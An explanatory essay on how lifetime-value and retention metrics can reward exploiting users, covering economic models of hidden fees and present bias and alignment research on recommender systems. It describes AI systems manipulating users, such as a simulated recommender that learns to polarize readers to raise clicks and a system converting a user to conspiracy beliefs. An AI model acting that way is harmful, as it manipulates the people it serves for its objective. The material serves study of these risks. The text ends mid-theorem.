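# When Long-Run Value Metrics Reward AI Systems for Exploiting Their Users

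## How a long-run value metric can reward harm to users

A long-run value metric is a number for what a business can expect from its customers or users over months or years. The best known is customer lifetime value, the total profit a business expects from one customer over the whole relationship. Others are the retention rate (the share of customers who stay from one period to the next) and the balance in a company's bank account after a year. Managers have long used such numbers to decide how much to spend on advertising or service. Software now also acts on them directly when it chooses which post to show next, when to send a reminder or how to answer a complaint.

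Long-run value metrics go up when a business serves people well, because satisfied people stay and pay. They also go up when people forget to cancel, overlook a fee or give up on a refund, and the metric alone doesn't show whether an increase came from good service.

The operator is the business that deploys an AI system and sets its goal. The user is the person the system deals with and ought to serve, often the operator's customer. When an airline puts a chatbot on its refund page, the airline is the operator and the passenger seeking a refund is the user. Operators' and users' interests often align, but here they conflict, at least in the short term, because the airline keeps the fare of every passenger who gives up.

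A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its designers or users really want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that designers can often measure a user's welfare only through proxies. Every proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone optimizes it. How badly a proxy misleads depends partly on its horizon, which is how far into the future an action's consequences count toward the objective. A system rewarded for clicks has a horizon of seconds, while one rewarded for renewals may have a horizon of years.

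Optimizing over long horizons requires particular training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method suits a firm only when its present actions change later conditions and the rewards arrive late. In successful applications, the learner has usually controlled one narrow decision within a system the firm already runs.

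*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal objective for recommendations on Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. It gives a reward of 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set window and 0 otherwise, and adds these rewards up over time. Return visits are too sparse and too delayed to train on well, so the engineers substitute behavior within a session that predicts return, such as saving an image or exploring further from it. They also penalize recommending images that people open and abandon within about a second. Behavior within a session is therefore a proxy for return visits, which are themselves a proxy for value to the user. Live experiments showed gains in engagement and retention. The results give no evidence of exploitation, and steering away from images that people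 abandon at once probably helps them. But the ideal objective gives a reward of 1 whether a user returns out of interest or out of a habit they would like to break.

### The lifetime-value formula

The textbook formula uses three quantities. The margin m is the profit a customer brings in each period. The retention rate r is the probability that a customer who pays in one period also pays in the next. The discount factor d is a number a little below 1 that reduces the value of later profit, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, d is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

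The first payment arrives at once and counts in full. The second arrives with probability r and is worth d times as much, so it adds mrd. The third adds m(rd)², and so on without end:

CLV = m + m(rd) + m(rd)² + … = m / (1 − rd)

If m is $100 a year and d is 1/1.1, raising the retention rate r from 80% to 90% increases a customer's lifetime value by half, from $367 to $550. Operators watch r closely because of this effect.

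Much of that value comes from years nobody has yet observed. Fader and Hardie (2017), in *Exploring the Distribution of Customer Lifetime Value (in Contractual Settings)*, take a cohort of 1,000 subscribers who pay $100 a year, of whom 631 renew after the first year and 326 are still subscribed in the fifth. Based on five years of payments, a new customer is worth $247. Projecting renewals beyond that raises the figure to $362, so nearly a third of the value lies beyond year five.

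Assuming a constant retention rate r is a simplification. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) gives an example in which a third of customers renew with probability 0.9 each year and the rest with probability 0.5. These probabilities stay fixed, but the cohort's retention rate rises from 63% to 80% in four years because the customers most likely to leave drop out first. Applying one average rate to the whole customer base understates its value by 38%.

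That correction improves the forecast of who will stay but doesn't explain why they stay. A subscriber who loves the service and one who has forgotten about it contribute equally to r. In *What Are Your Customers Really Worth*, Gupta and Lehmann describe "vulnerable customers", who are worth a lot to the firm but get little from it, some of them long-standing customers who remain "largely through inertia". Inertia here means continuing to pay because stopping takes attention or effort. They grant that such customers are in a sense exploited, but consider the relationship unstable because a competitor may take these customers away, and they advise firms to offer them something better. On that view, a firm with a long enough outlook would treat them well out of self-interest.

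### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation here means gaining from a person's mistake, inattention or weak self-control in a way that leaves them worse off, as they would judge it if they knew the facts, whatever an outsider thinks they ought to buy. Kőszegi's *Behavioral Contract Theory* describes a closely related idea in economics called exploitative contracting, the study of contracts whose main purpose is to take advantage of people's mistakes. A trained system can produce the same result even if nobody intended it.

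Philosophers use the word more widely. For the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and that can happen even in a bargain that leaves both sides better off. The narrower sense leaves out several things that also raise revenue:

- **Persuasion.** A gym shows a member accurate figures on how much more often people train when they book classes, and the member upgrades. Carroll and colleagues draw the line at awareness and assent: a persuaded person knows about the influence and accepts it. Accuracy helps but does not settle the matter, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes, a seller can still manipulate through the choice of which facts to present.
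- **A high but visible price.** John Locke held that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, provided the price is the going rate there and buyers can afford it. The buyers pay a lot, but they know what they are paying and for what.
- **Honest error.** A billing fault charges some customers twice, and the company refunds them when it finds out.

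Each boundary has hard cases. Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. The captain sees the price and makes no mistake, so this is exploitation in the philosophers' sense but not in the narrower one. An honest error can also become a hard case under optimization. Suppose a software fault hides the cancellation link from some subscribers, and an automated test then shows higher retention in that group. If the operator's system keeps the faulty page because of its score, the company is now gaining from a confusion that nobody planned.

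### A $10 subscription

Consider a service that costs $10 a month. Everyone who signs up values it at the first payment. Each month after that, 5% of those who still value it stop doing so. With a reminder email, someone who has stopped valuing the service has a 10% chance of noticing the charge and cancelling before each payment. To keep the arithmetic simple, later payments count in full (d = 1).

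The wanted payments follow the lifetime formula with r = 0.95, so their expected value is $10 / 0.05 = $200, or 20 months of payments. Every user eventually loses interest. After that, the chance of making a first unwanted payment is 0.9, a second 0.81, and so on, so the expected number of unwanted payments is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, worth $90. Expected lifetime revenue is $290, and 31% of it comes from unwanted payments.

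The operator can either improve the product, so that only 4% of users lose interest each month, or drop the reminder, so that only 5% of uninterested users notice before each payment.

| Version of the service | Revenue from wanted months | Revenue from unwanted months | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $200 | $90 | $290 |
| Better product | $250 | $90 | $340 |
| No reminder | $200 | $190 | $390 |

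Improving the product adds $50, while removing the reminder email adds $100. All of that $100 comes from people who no longer want what they are paying for, and nearly half of the operator's revenue now comes from such people. Removing an email also costs less than improving a product, so the gap in profit is wider than the gap in revenue. If money loses 1% of its value each month, the gains shrink to about $31 and $64, but removing the reminder still adds more.

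The noticing rates are realistic, since *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates monthly attention at 4% to 50% across ten services.

A short test would hardly register either change. Over the first three payments, the original service brings in about $29.81 per subscriber. The better product adds 3.8 cents to that, and the missing reminder adds 9.5 cents. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter would need close to 30,000 subscribers in each group for the better product and about 4,000 for the missing reminder. The short test offers no protection, because it too puts the harmful change ahead, by about six cents. When measured by lifetime revenue, that gap is $50, which is enough to drive a decision.

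The metric does not inherently favor harm. Starting from the original service, cutting the rate at which people lose interest by one percentage point is worth $50, while cutting the rate at which they notice by one point is worth only $11. Dropping the reminder comes out ahead because it cuts the noticing rate by five points. An operator who could halve the rate of lost interest, from 5% to 2.5%, would gain $200 and should prefer that. The outcome depends on which changes are available, how large they are and what they cost. Using a formal model, *Exploitative Innovation* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) finds that firms often have a stronger incentive to raise hidden prices than to improve the product, provided they cannot hand back all the hidden profit through lower visible prices.

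The example also shows how little an operator can learn from payment records. If the two original rates are swapped, so that 10% of customers lose interest each month and only 5% of the uninterested notice, lifetime revenue is still $290, but $100 comes from wanted months and $190 from unwanted ones. The probability of each possible number of payments is also the same in both cases. A good service with fairly attentive customers and a poor service with inattentive ones would therefore produce the same billing data, and a system that learns only from billing data could not tell them apart, however much of it the operator collected.

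### Two effects of a longer horizon

Optimizing over a longer horizon is usually meant to protect users. Wang and colleagues warn that optimizing immediate engagement alone could hurt long-term user value, and Carroll and colleagues report that large platforms became interested in long-term metrics partly to reduce clickbait.

The same $10 service shows why that can work. Suppose the operator adds a surprise $5 charge to the first bill, and resentment raises the monthly loss of interest from 5% to 6%. The charge gains $4.96 per subscriber over three payments but loses $28 over the whole relationship, because wanted revenue falls from $200 to about $167. A system would therefore adopt the charge if its horizon were three months but reject it if its horizon were the subscriber's lifetime.

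The gain from the missing reminder, by contrast, grows as the horizon lengthens, because it arrives slowly, in small payments that people overlook. Carroll and colleagues use addiction to illustrate the general point. They note that a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable one could try over many steps. They add that this kind of slow manipulation is probably harder to detect than the clickbait it replaces.

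The two cases differ in whether the people who lose out notice, and whether their reaction affects the metric. The surprise charge makes people angry while they can still leave, whereas the missing reminder works only on people who are not paying attention. Omitting the reminder could still backfire if they found out and told others, but the $100 gain would disappear only if the operator lost more than a quarter of its new sign-ups or the monthly loss of interest doubled to 10%.

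The question now applies to AI agents that run whole businesses, as well as to subscriptions and social media. Vending-Bench, for example, is a simulation that scores a language model on the money its vending business holds after a year. A metric with a longer horizon captures more of the losses from broken trust, but also more of the gains from slow exploitation. Which effect is larger, and when?

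## Economic models of profit from customers' mistakes

Economists have worked on this question for more than two decades, mostly with models in which a profit-seeking firm sells to people who make a predictable mistake. These models are too simple to show how often exploitation happens, but they help identify the conditions it needs to survive. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) works out when exploitation can survive competition, even though a rival firm could expose the trick to try to win over the customers.

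### A hotel with a hidden charge

Gabaix and Laibson's model has a base good, which everyone shops for, and an add-on, which some people don't think about until later. Hotels advertise rooms but also charge for parking. Printer makers advertise cheap printers and sell expensive ink, which Gabaix and Laibson estimate costs ten times the price of the printer over its life. In one survey they cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Such a charge is a shrouded fee if the seller could disclose it when the customer is choosing but doesn't.

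Naive customers, a share a of all customers, choose a hotel by the room price alone and later pay for the add-on. The rest are sophisticated. They expect a high charge even when they can't see it, because a hotel has no reason to hide a low one. They can avoid the charge by taking a precaution in advance, such as coming by taxi, which takes effort they value at e. The most a hotel can charge for the add-on is P, because above that even naive guests would refuse or complain, or legal limits would apply. The effort e is smaller than P, so sophisticated customers would rather take the precaution than pay the maximum charge.

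Each hotel sets both prices and decides whether to disclose the add-on price, which it can do for free. Guests then pick a hotel, and the sophisticated ones decide whether to take the precaution. At the hotel, everyone sees the add-on price, and those who took no precaution pay it.

Suppose the add-on costs the hotel nothing to provide. A hotel that hides the price does best to charge P. Sophisticated guests avoid it and naive guests pay, so the hotel collects aP per guest on average. A hotel that discloses the price does best to charge e, the highest amount at which sophisticated guests would rather pay than take the precaution. Everyone then pays, and the hotel collects e per guest. Hiding the price brings in more when

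aP > e, or equivalently a > e/P.

Competition then pushes the room price down until hotels break even. If a room costs c to supply, it sells for c − aP when hotels hide the add-on price and for c − e when they disclose it. Weaker competition adds the same markup to the room price either way, so the industry earns the same profit whether hotels hide the add-on price or disclose it.

In one example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply, half the guests are naive (a = 0.5), the maximum charge is $20, and a precaution costs $5. Hotels hide the charge because the naive share is well above the threshold e/P, which is $5/$20 = 0.25.

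| | Add-on price hidden | Add-on price disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | $90 | $95 |
| Add-on price | $20 | $5 |
| Total cost to a naive guest | $110 | $100 |
| Total cost to a sophisticated guest, including effort | $95 | $100 |
| Hotel's profit per guest | $0 | $0 |

The room sells for $10 less than it costs to supply, and for $5 less than it would if hotels disclosed the charge. Compared with disclosure, naive guests end up $10 worse off and sophisticated guests $5 better off. The average guest loses $2.50, because the sophisticated half each put in effort worth $5 to avoid a service that costs nothing to provide.

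A naive guest's loss is (1 − a)P in general, so it grows as naive guests become rarer. Teaching only some guests about the charge can therefore hurt those who remain naive. Suppose a consumer magazine, or software that shops on people's behalf, reduces the naive share from 50% to 30%. The guests who learn about the charge now pay $99 instead of $110. But hotels collect less from parking and raise the room price to $94, so guests who are still naive pay $114, up from $110. Hotels switch to open pricing only when the naive share drops below 25%, and then everyone pays $100.

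If every guest were naive and hotels competed, no guest would lose from the hidden charge. Sarver's lecture notes on the model, *Shrouded Attributes* (2024), work through this case with a $20 charge and a $100 cost. Competing hotels sell the room for $80, so each guest pays $100 in total. A monopoly charges $120 for the room plus the $20, which is $20 more than the stay is worth to the guest. Competition therefore helps naive customers a great deal in this model, even though the hidden charge remains. It returns all the money from hidden charges through lower room prices, but when only some guests are naive, they alone pay the charge while every guest gets the lower price.

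### The curse of debiasing

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that such arrangements would not last, because a seller could lower its add-on price, raise its base price, tell buyers that its total was lower, and keep part of the savings as profit.

Suppose a rival hotel across the street charges $100 for a room with free parking and advertises the first hotel's $20 parking charge. A naive guest who reads the advertisement learns that her usual hotel really costs her $110. She also learns that she can avoid the charge by taking a taxi, so her usual room would cost her $90 plus $5 worth of inconvenience. That is less than the rival's $100, so she stays where she is. To win her, the rival would have to charge less than $95 in total, which is below its cost.

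The advertisement makes the guest $15 better off, costs the old hotel $20 in revenue and earns the rival nothing. The old hotel has no reason to educate her either, because it makes $10 from her while she is naive and loses $10 once she knows about the charge. Correcting a customer's mistake benefits the customer, but no firm can capture any of that benefit, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing. The hotel also can't turn sophisticated guests away, because it can't distinguish them from naive ones when they book.

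In general, a rival that discloses its charge can collect at most e for the add-on and must match a room price of c − aP, so its profit per guest is at most e − aP. By the same inequality as before, this is negative whenever hiding the price is worthwhile.

Making the fee easy to avoid therefore helps it survive. If avoiding the parking charge took $15 of effort instead of $5, staying at the old hotel would cost an informed guest $105. The rival could charge her $102, make a profit and break the arrangement. Shapiro's argument works in that case because the threshold e/P rises to 0.75, above the naive guests' share of 0.5.

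One hotel's disclosure also informs other hotels' customers, so the market can have two stable outcomes. If advertising reaches more than half of the naive guests in the example, fewer than 25% of all guests remain naive. No hotel then gains by returning to a $20 charge on its own, so open pricing can last once it has begun, even though no hotel would have started it alone. A rule requiring all the hotels to disclose at once could move the market to open pricing. Demand for such a rule may be weak, though. Sarver repeats a remark from Kőszegi's *Behavioral Contract Theory* that the market moves money from naive to sophisticated customers, and that everybody expects to benefit because nobody believes they are naive.

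### Price floors and inferior products

The hotels make no extra profit because they can cut the room price as far as they like, but many sellers can't cut their prices so freely. American law keeps mutual funds from offering discounts to new investors, and a card issuer that paid people to sign up would attract people who took the money and never used the card. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) include such a price floor in a model where naive customers overlook an additional price that, unlike the parking charge, no buyer can avoid.

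Suppose an account costs a firm $20 a year to run and is worth $30 a year to a customer. The visible price is zero, the lowest it can go, and the firm collects $45 a year in fees that naive customers overlook. Each customer then pays $45 for something worth $30, and the firm makes $25. A firm that disclosed the fees could charge at most $30, but it would win the whole market and make $10 on every customer. Hiding the fees is therefore at least as profitable for a firm with 40% of the market or more, since 40% of $25 is $10. Two equal firms would both hide them. With three, hiding would earn each firm a third of $25, or $8.33, per customer in the market, so one of them would disclose the fees, and competition would bring the price down to $20.

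Writing F for the lowest possible visible price, H for the hidden price, c for the cost and v for what the product is worth to the customer, firms keep hiding the price if

s(F + H − c) ≥ v − c

holds for each of them. The left side is what a firm earns by hiding, and the right side is the most it could earn by disclosing.

If the account is worth only $15 to customers, the right side of the condition is negative, because nobody who knew the full price would pay enough to cover the cost. No firm then gains by disclosing, so even a hundred competitors could go on charging $45 for something worth $15. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that an industry that attracts many entrants but still doesn't disclose its fees is probably selling something that costs more to provide than it is worth to customers.

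A better alternative can make things worse by removing firms' reason to disclose hidden fees. If the $30 account competes with a plain one that also costs $20 to provide, is worth $35 and sells at cost with no hidden fees, sophisticated customers choose the plain account. Naive customers compare a "free" account worth $30 with a $20 account worth $35, and choose the free one. A firm that told them the truth would send them to the plain account, which earns no profit. Three firms were enough to force disclosure without the plain account, but no number is enough once it is available. The presence of sophisticated customers doesn't help, because they have already switched to the plain account.

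Some firms do have a reason to educate customers. A firm that can supply the plain account at a lower cost than its rivals earns a margin on it, and will tell naive customers about the hidden fees when that margin is larger than its share of the profits from those fees. A specialist that receives almost none of those profits needs only a small margin. Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why Vanguard, which specializes in low-fee index funds, makes some effort to educate investors. They expect the effort to stay limited where the margin is thin and education is expensive.

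These results depend on the floor. Without it, firms in the model return all the hidden revenue through a lower visible price. Every customer pays the hidden price, so no customer subsidizes another, and customers pay in total what the account costs. Where a floor binds, customer lifetime value reflects the $25 margin on the worse account and the zero margin on the better one. An operator that ranked products by lifetime value would therefore steer people toward the worse account. Heidhues and colleagues expect firms to steer customers this way through advertising and commissions.

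### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

Customers can also understand every price and still misjudge their own future behavior. Gabaix and Laibson credit Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier with a 2004 theory in which people who don't recognize their self-control problems subsidize people who do.

Suppose a gym member plans eight sessions a month. Each session is worth $12 to her in later health, and the effort of going, in dollar terms, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $12. When she signs up, every session looks worthwhile. But on the day, she gives later benefits only half their weight, so the session seems worth $6 and she goes only when the effort is below that. She expected to go eight times a month, but on average she goes four. Economists call this underweighting of later benefits present bias, and they call a person naive about it if she doesn't foresee it.

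The gym can profit from the gap between the eight visits a month the member expects to make and the four she makes. Suppose each visit costs the gym $2, and charging per visit doesn't affect how often she goes. If the gym drops a $2 charge per visit and raises its monthly fee, she expects to save $16 a month and will accept a fee increase of up to $16, while the gym gives up only $8 in charges. A profit-maximizing gym therefore prices visits below cost and earns its money from the flat fee.

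For things that are pleasant now and costly later, the opposite is profitable. A cardholder who expects to carry $200 of debt but ends up carrying $1,000 expects each extra percentage point of annual interest to cost her $2, while the issuer collects $10. The issuer therefore profits from offering rewards at the start and charging high interest afterwards. Renewals work the same way. If a customer thinks she has a 10% chance of forgetting to cancel a $60 renewal and the real chance is 50%, she counts the renewal as a $6 cost when deciding, but it brings the seller $30 on average. Fees that come late in the contract and obstacles to leaving are profitable for the same reason.

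Pricing visits below cost doesn't prove exploitation, however. A member who knows she tends to skip sessions might deliberately choose a flat fee because free visits make it easier to go. The same contract can exploit a naive member who doesn't expect to skip sessions, so the prices alone aren't enough to tell whether members are being exploited.

*Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* extends the theory to loans with a penalty for postponing repayment. In its model, a borrower who misjudges her self-control even slightly picks a contract under which she postpones part of the repayment and pays the penalty. Because she expects to repay on time, she also underestimates the cost of the loan and borrows too much. The harm comes from the abrupt jump in the penalty, so a rule that requires costs to rise smoothly with the amount postponed can make borrowers better off.

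### A platform that knows which products disappoint

In all these models, the seller knows what mistake people make on average. A platform with data on millions of people can also predict which product will mislead a given user. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study the effects of this ability in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*.

In this model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and some bad products are "glossy", which means that their appeal hides their faults for a while. A mobile game that lets new players win early is an example. The user can't observe a product's quality. She learns that a product is bad only when bad news arrives, which can't happen while the gloss lasts. She knows that glossy products exist and allows for them correctly on average. Her only mistake is not realizing that the platform has learned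 from people like her which products are glossy, so she draws no conclusions from what it chooses to show her.

Suppose a platform offers two apps. A good app is worth $10 a month to the user, and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each app has an even chance of being good, and she knows that half of all bad apps are glossy. The platform charges whatever she expects an app to be worth, which is $5 a month at the start. As time passes without bad news, she becomes more confident that the app is good, and the platform raises the price to match.

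If the platform knows no more than she does, she gets on average what she pays for. Now let it know that app A is glossy and app B isn't. App A must be bad, so she would pay $5 a month for nothing. App B can't be one of the glossy bad apps, which raises its chance of being good to two in three. It is worth $6.67 a month on average and she would pay $5. The platform can help her or cheat her, and how long the gloss lasts determines which is more profitable:

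- **The gloss fades fast.** Bad news about app A soon arrives and ends its sales, while app B will probably go on selling. The platform steers the user to app B, and she gains from the platform's knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.
- **The gloss lasts.** App A will produce no bad news for a long time, while app B has a one in three chance of being bad with nothing to mask it. App A is now the safer source of income, so the platform offers it first. This is the manipulation effect.

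Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, whatever the platform's discount rate, the platform's knowledge makes users better off if fading is fast enough and worse off if it is slow enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so higher profit doesn't indicate whether users are better or worse off.

The platform's horizon still matters between those extremes. Suppose bad news about an unmasked bad app takes a month to arrive on average, and gloss lasts ten months on average. Solving the model for the two apps shows that a platform looking about one month ahead narrowly prefers the glossy app, while one looking about ten months ahead clearly prefers app B. The more patient platform prefers app B because an app with a long clean record can command a high price, and the glossy app is unlikely to last long enough to build that record. So a longer horizon protects the user if she will be disappointed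 within it. If the gloss never fades, the platform offers the glossy app first no matter how patient it is.

A larger catalog makes the harm worse because the platform chooses which app to offer the user. In the example, each app has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy app is 44% with two apps and 94% with ten. When gloss is durable and the apps look about equally good at the start, the platform needs only one glossy app. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, once the catalog is large enough, each further product raises the platform's profit and lowers the user's welfare.

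Much of this result depends on the user's one mistake, which is not understanding what the platform knows. If she did understand, she could treat any offer other than the best-looking product as a warning, and the platform could then make no use of its data, even to help her. The model also has only one platform. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary by the same economists for the Brookings Institution, questions whether several competing platforms would necessarily manipulate less, and suggests it may depend on how far users recognize the possibility of manipulation. This fits the hotel case, where competition lowered what naive guests paid in total but didn't remove the hidden charge.

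### When repeat purchase disciplines sellers

The standard reply to these models is that most businesses need their customers to come back. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) discusses the best-known version of this argument, published by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981. In that version, a seller of good products charges more than they cost to make, and would lose this margin on all its future sales if it cheated. Rasmusen and Perri point out that the argument relies on buyers knowing the seller's costs, because otherwise buyers can't tell whether the margin is large enough to deter cheating.

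The lifetime-value formula shows how far the reply reaches. Let a business earn a margin m from each customer each month, with retention rate r and discount factor d. It considers adding a hidden monthly charge g. Each month a fraction q of the customers who would otherwise have stayed discover the charge and leave. An honest business is worth m/(1 − rd) per customer and one with the charge (m + g)/(1 − rd(1 − q)), so the charge pays if

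g > mq × rd/(1 − rd).

With a $10 margin, 95% retention and no discounting, the right side is $190 times q, so a $5 charge pays only if fewer than about 2.6% of customers discover it each month. If the business discounts profit by half for each month of delay (d = 0.5), the same charge pays even if half of customers discover it each month. As with the surprise charge and the missing reminder in the $10 subscription, a business's patience protects customers mainly from charges they notice.

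The formula also assumes that customers leave when they discover the charge, but in Gabaix and Laibson's model they stay. A guest who finds out about the parking fee keeps booking the cheap room and takes a taxi to avoid the fee. Repeat purchases can still make hiding the fee less profitable, because naive customers become sophisticated as they learn about it. If the fee comes up once a month for a year, with the same numbers as before, hiding it earns an average of $10 for each month that naive customers fail to notice it, while disclosing it earns $5 every month, or $60 in total. Hiding the fee is therefore more profitable if naive customers take more than six months to learn.

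Bank records suggest that customers learn, but Gabaix and Laibson expect new customers, forgetting and newly invented fees to keep causing mistakes. They also mention a rival explanation from Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff, who think that firms with high add-on prices are often short-sighted themselves and would earn more in the long run from a reputation for fairness. If that is right, a longer horizon would solve the problem. But this explanation requires people to resent a hidden charge enough to leave a seller that is still their cheapest option. Some surely do, but Gabaix and Laibson's model includes resentment only as one of the limits on how high the charge can go.

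Repeat purchase should be more effective against the deceptive accounts that Heidhues and colleagues describe, because their customers pay more than the product is worth to them. Anyone who added up the fees would leave, but the fees are hard to add up. A fund's management fee, for example, is taken out of the returns, so customers never receive a bill. Misjudged self-control may be even harder to correct. A single bill can reveal a fee, but a gym member who stayed away in March can always blame a busy month. Gym and overdraft records can show how fast people learn in practice.

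Acemoglu and colleagues' model is the hardest case for the reply because the user buys repeatedly, but gloss keeps the relevant experience from her. Each month without bad news makes her trust the product more and raises the price she will pay. Until the bad news comes, she pays what she would have paid for a good product.

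## Why a far-sighted learning system has reason to influence its user

In most of the economic models, the seller profits from a mistake that customers already make. A learning system can also change what customers know, what they focus on, which habits they form and eventually what they want. Some researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, argue that a capable system with a long horizon will tend to do this whenever doing so serves its objective, even if nobody at the operator thought of it.

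*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) made an early version of the argument about the algorithms that choose which posts people see on a social network. Suppose the network advertises energy drinks. A simple algorithm would show the advertisement to a student who is awake late before an exam. A more capable one might sell more drinks over several months by showing her posts that disrupt her sleep. No engineer would have to plan this, but the algorithm would need detailed data on users, a way to measure their responses and the ability to learn complicated strategies.

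### The argument step by step

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The reward depends on the user's state. Someone with a habit opens an app more often, and someone who has forgotten a subscription keeps paying for it.
2. The system's actions affect that state, for example through the posts it shows or the reminders it leaves out.
3. The objective counts later rewards as well as immediate ones.
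4. The system can bring about some change in the user that earns enough extra reward to repay what the change costs.

If all four conditions hold, a system that maximizes reward will change the user. Nobody has to intend this, because reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior earns reward, whether it improves the service or changes the user.

The horizon matters most for the fourth premise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings gains from converting him only if its horizon covers at least three steps.

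They also prove a general result for a simple setting in which a system can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another. Let r₁ be the best long-run average reward if the user never changes, and r₂ the average that the system can earn after the change. If r₂ is greater than r₁, every optimal strategy changes the user once the horizon is long enough. Roughly, if the system loses K in reward by making the change, it gains overall when more than K/(r₂ − r₁) steps remain afterward.

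### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for everything else that matters, with arrows running from causes to effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if affecting X is a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if it contains a path of arrows

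decision → X → reward.

Under the formal definition, the incentive exists if, whichever best strategy the system follows, the expected reward would change if X alone responded as though the system had chosen some different action. The action's other effects are held fixed.

In the $10 subscription, sending or omitting a reminder affects whether the user is aware of the charge, and that awareness affects the next payment. The system can therefore have an incentive to control the user's awareness. Now suppose that a chatbot's long replies annoy people, but the annoyance has no effect on what they pay, and so none on the system's reward. The system then has no incentive either to annoy people or to avoid annoying them. Some of the harm from a long-run metric may be a side effect of this kind.

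A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. It also looks the same whether the operator would profit from users being more aware or less aware.

### User tampering in a simulated recommender

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies this method to systems that recommend news and social media posts. It defines user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement.

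Their diagram includes the user's interests, which the system doesn't observe directly. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics. Recommendations can change these interests, which affect later clicks. The path needed for an instrumental control incentive therefore exists even if the system doesn't explicitly model anyone's interests.

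Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if changing the user would raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations couldn't change people.

To test whether a system would learn to influence its users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns one point per click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Drawing loosely on research into polarization, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan. Each such article multiplies a partisan user's chance of clicking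 on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, though that chance can't exceed 75%.

The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their tastes. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half these users were more partisan, and it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with partisan users whose profiles were not in the training population.

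A simplified calculation shows why showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles by exactly 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the user's click rate on left-wing articles would have reached its ceiling. In a session of eight articles or fewer, even one right-wing article would lose more clicks than it gained.

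The simulation shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the opportunity, so it is little evidence of how often real recommenders have one. They also report similar rewards for a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. They find it worrying that training still converged on tampering when a safer policy did about as well. But the simple rule would also show a partisan user about three opposing articles by chance, so some of its clicks came from polarization too. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much reward a recommender would lose by avoiding polarization altogether.

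### What happens to the things an objective omits

A metric can also harm people by leaving out things they value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. The person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, prevents them from all increasing without limit. Each attribute s_k has a minimum value b_k. The system maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

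The paper's first theorem shows that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute.

That might be acceptable if the floors are high. Their second theorem gives the condition under which the result can be as bad as one likes. It says that the set of states

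{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every utility level u if and only if the following holds for every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute k: there is a threshold B such that, if b_k is below B, full optimization eventually drives utility down to u or lower.

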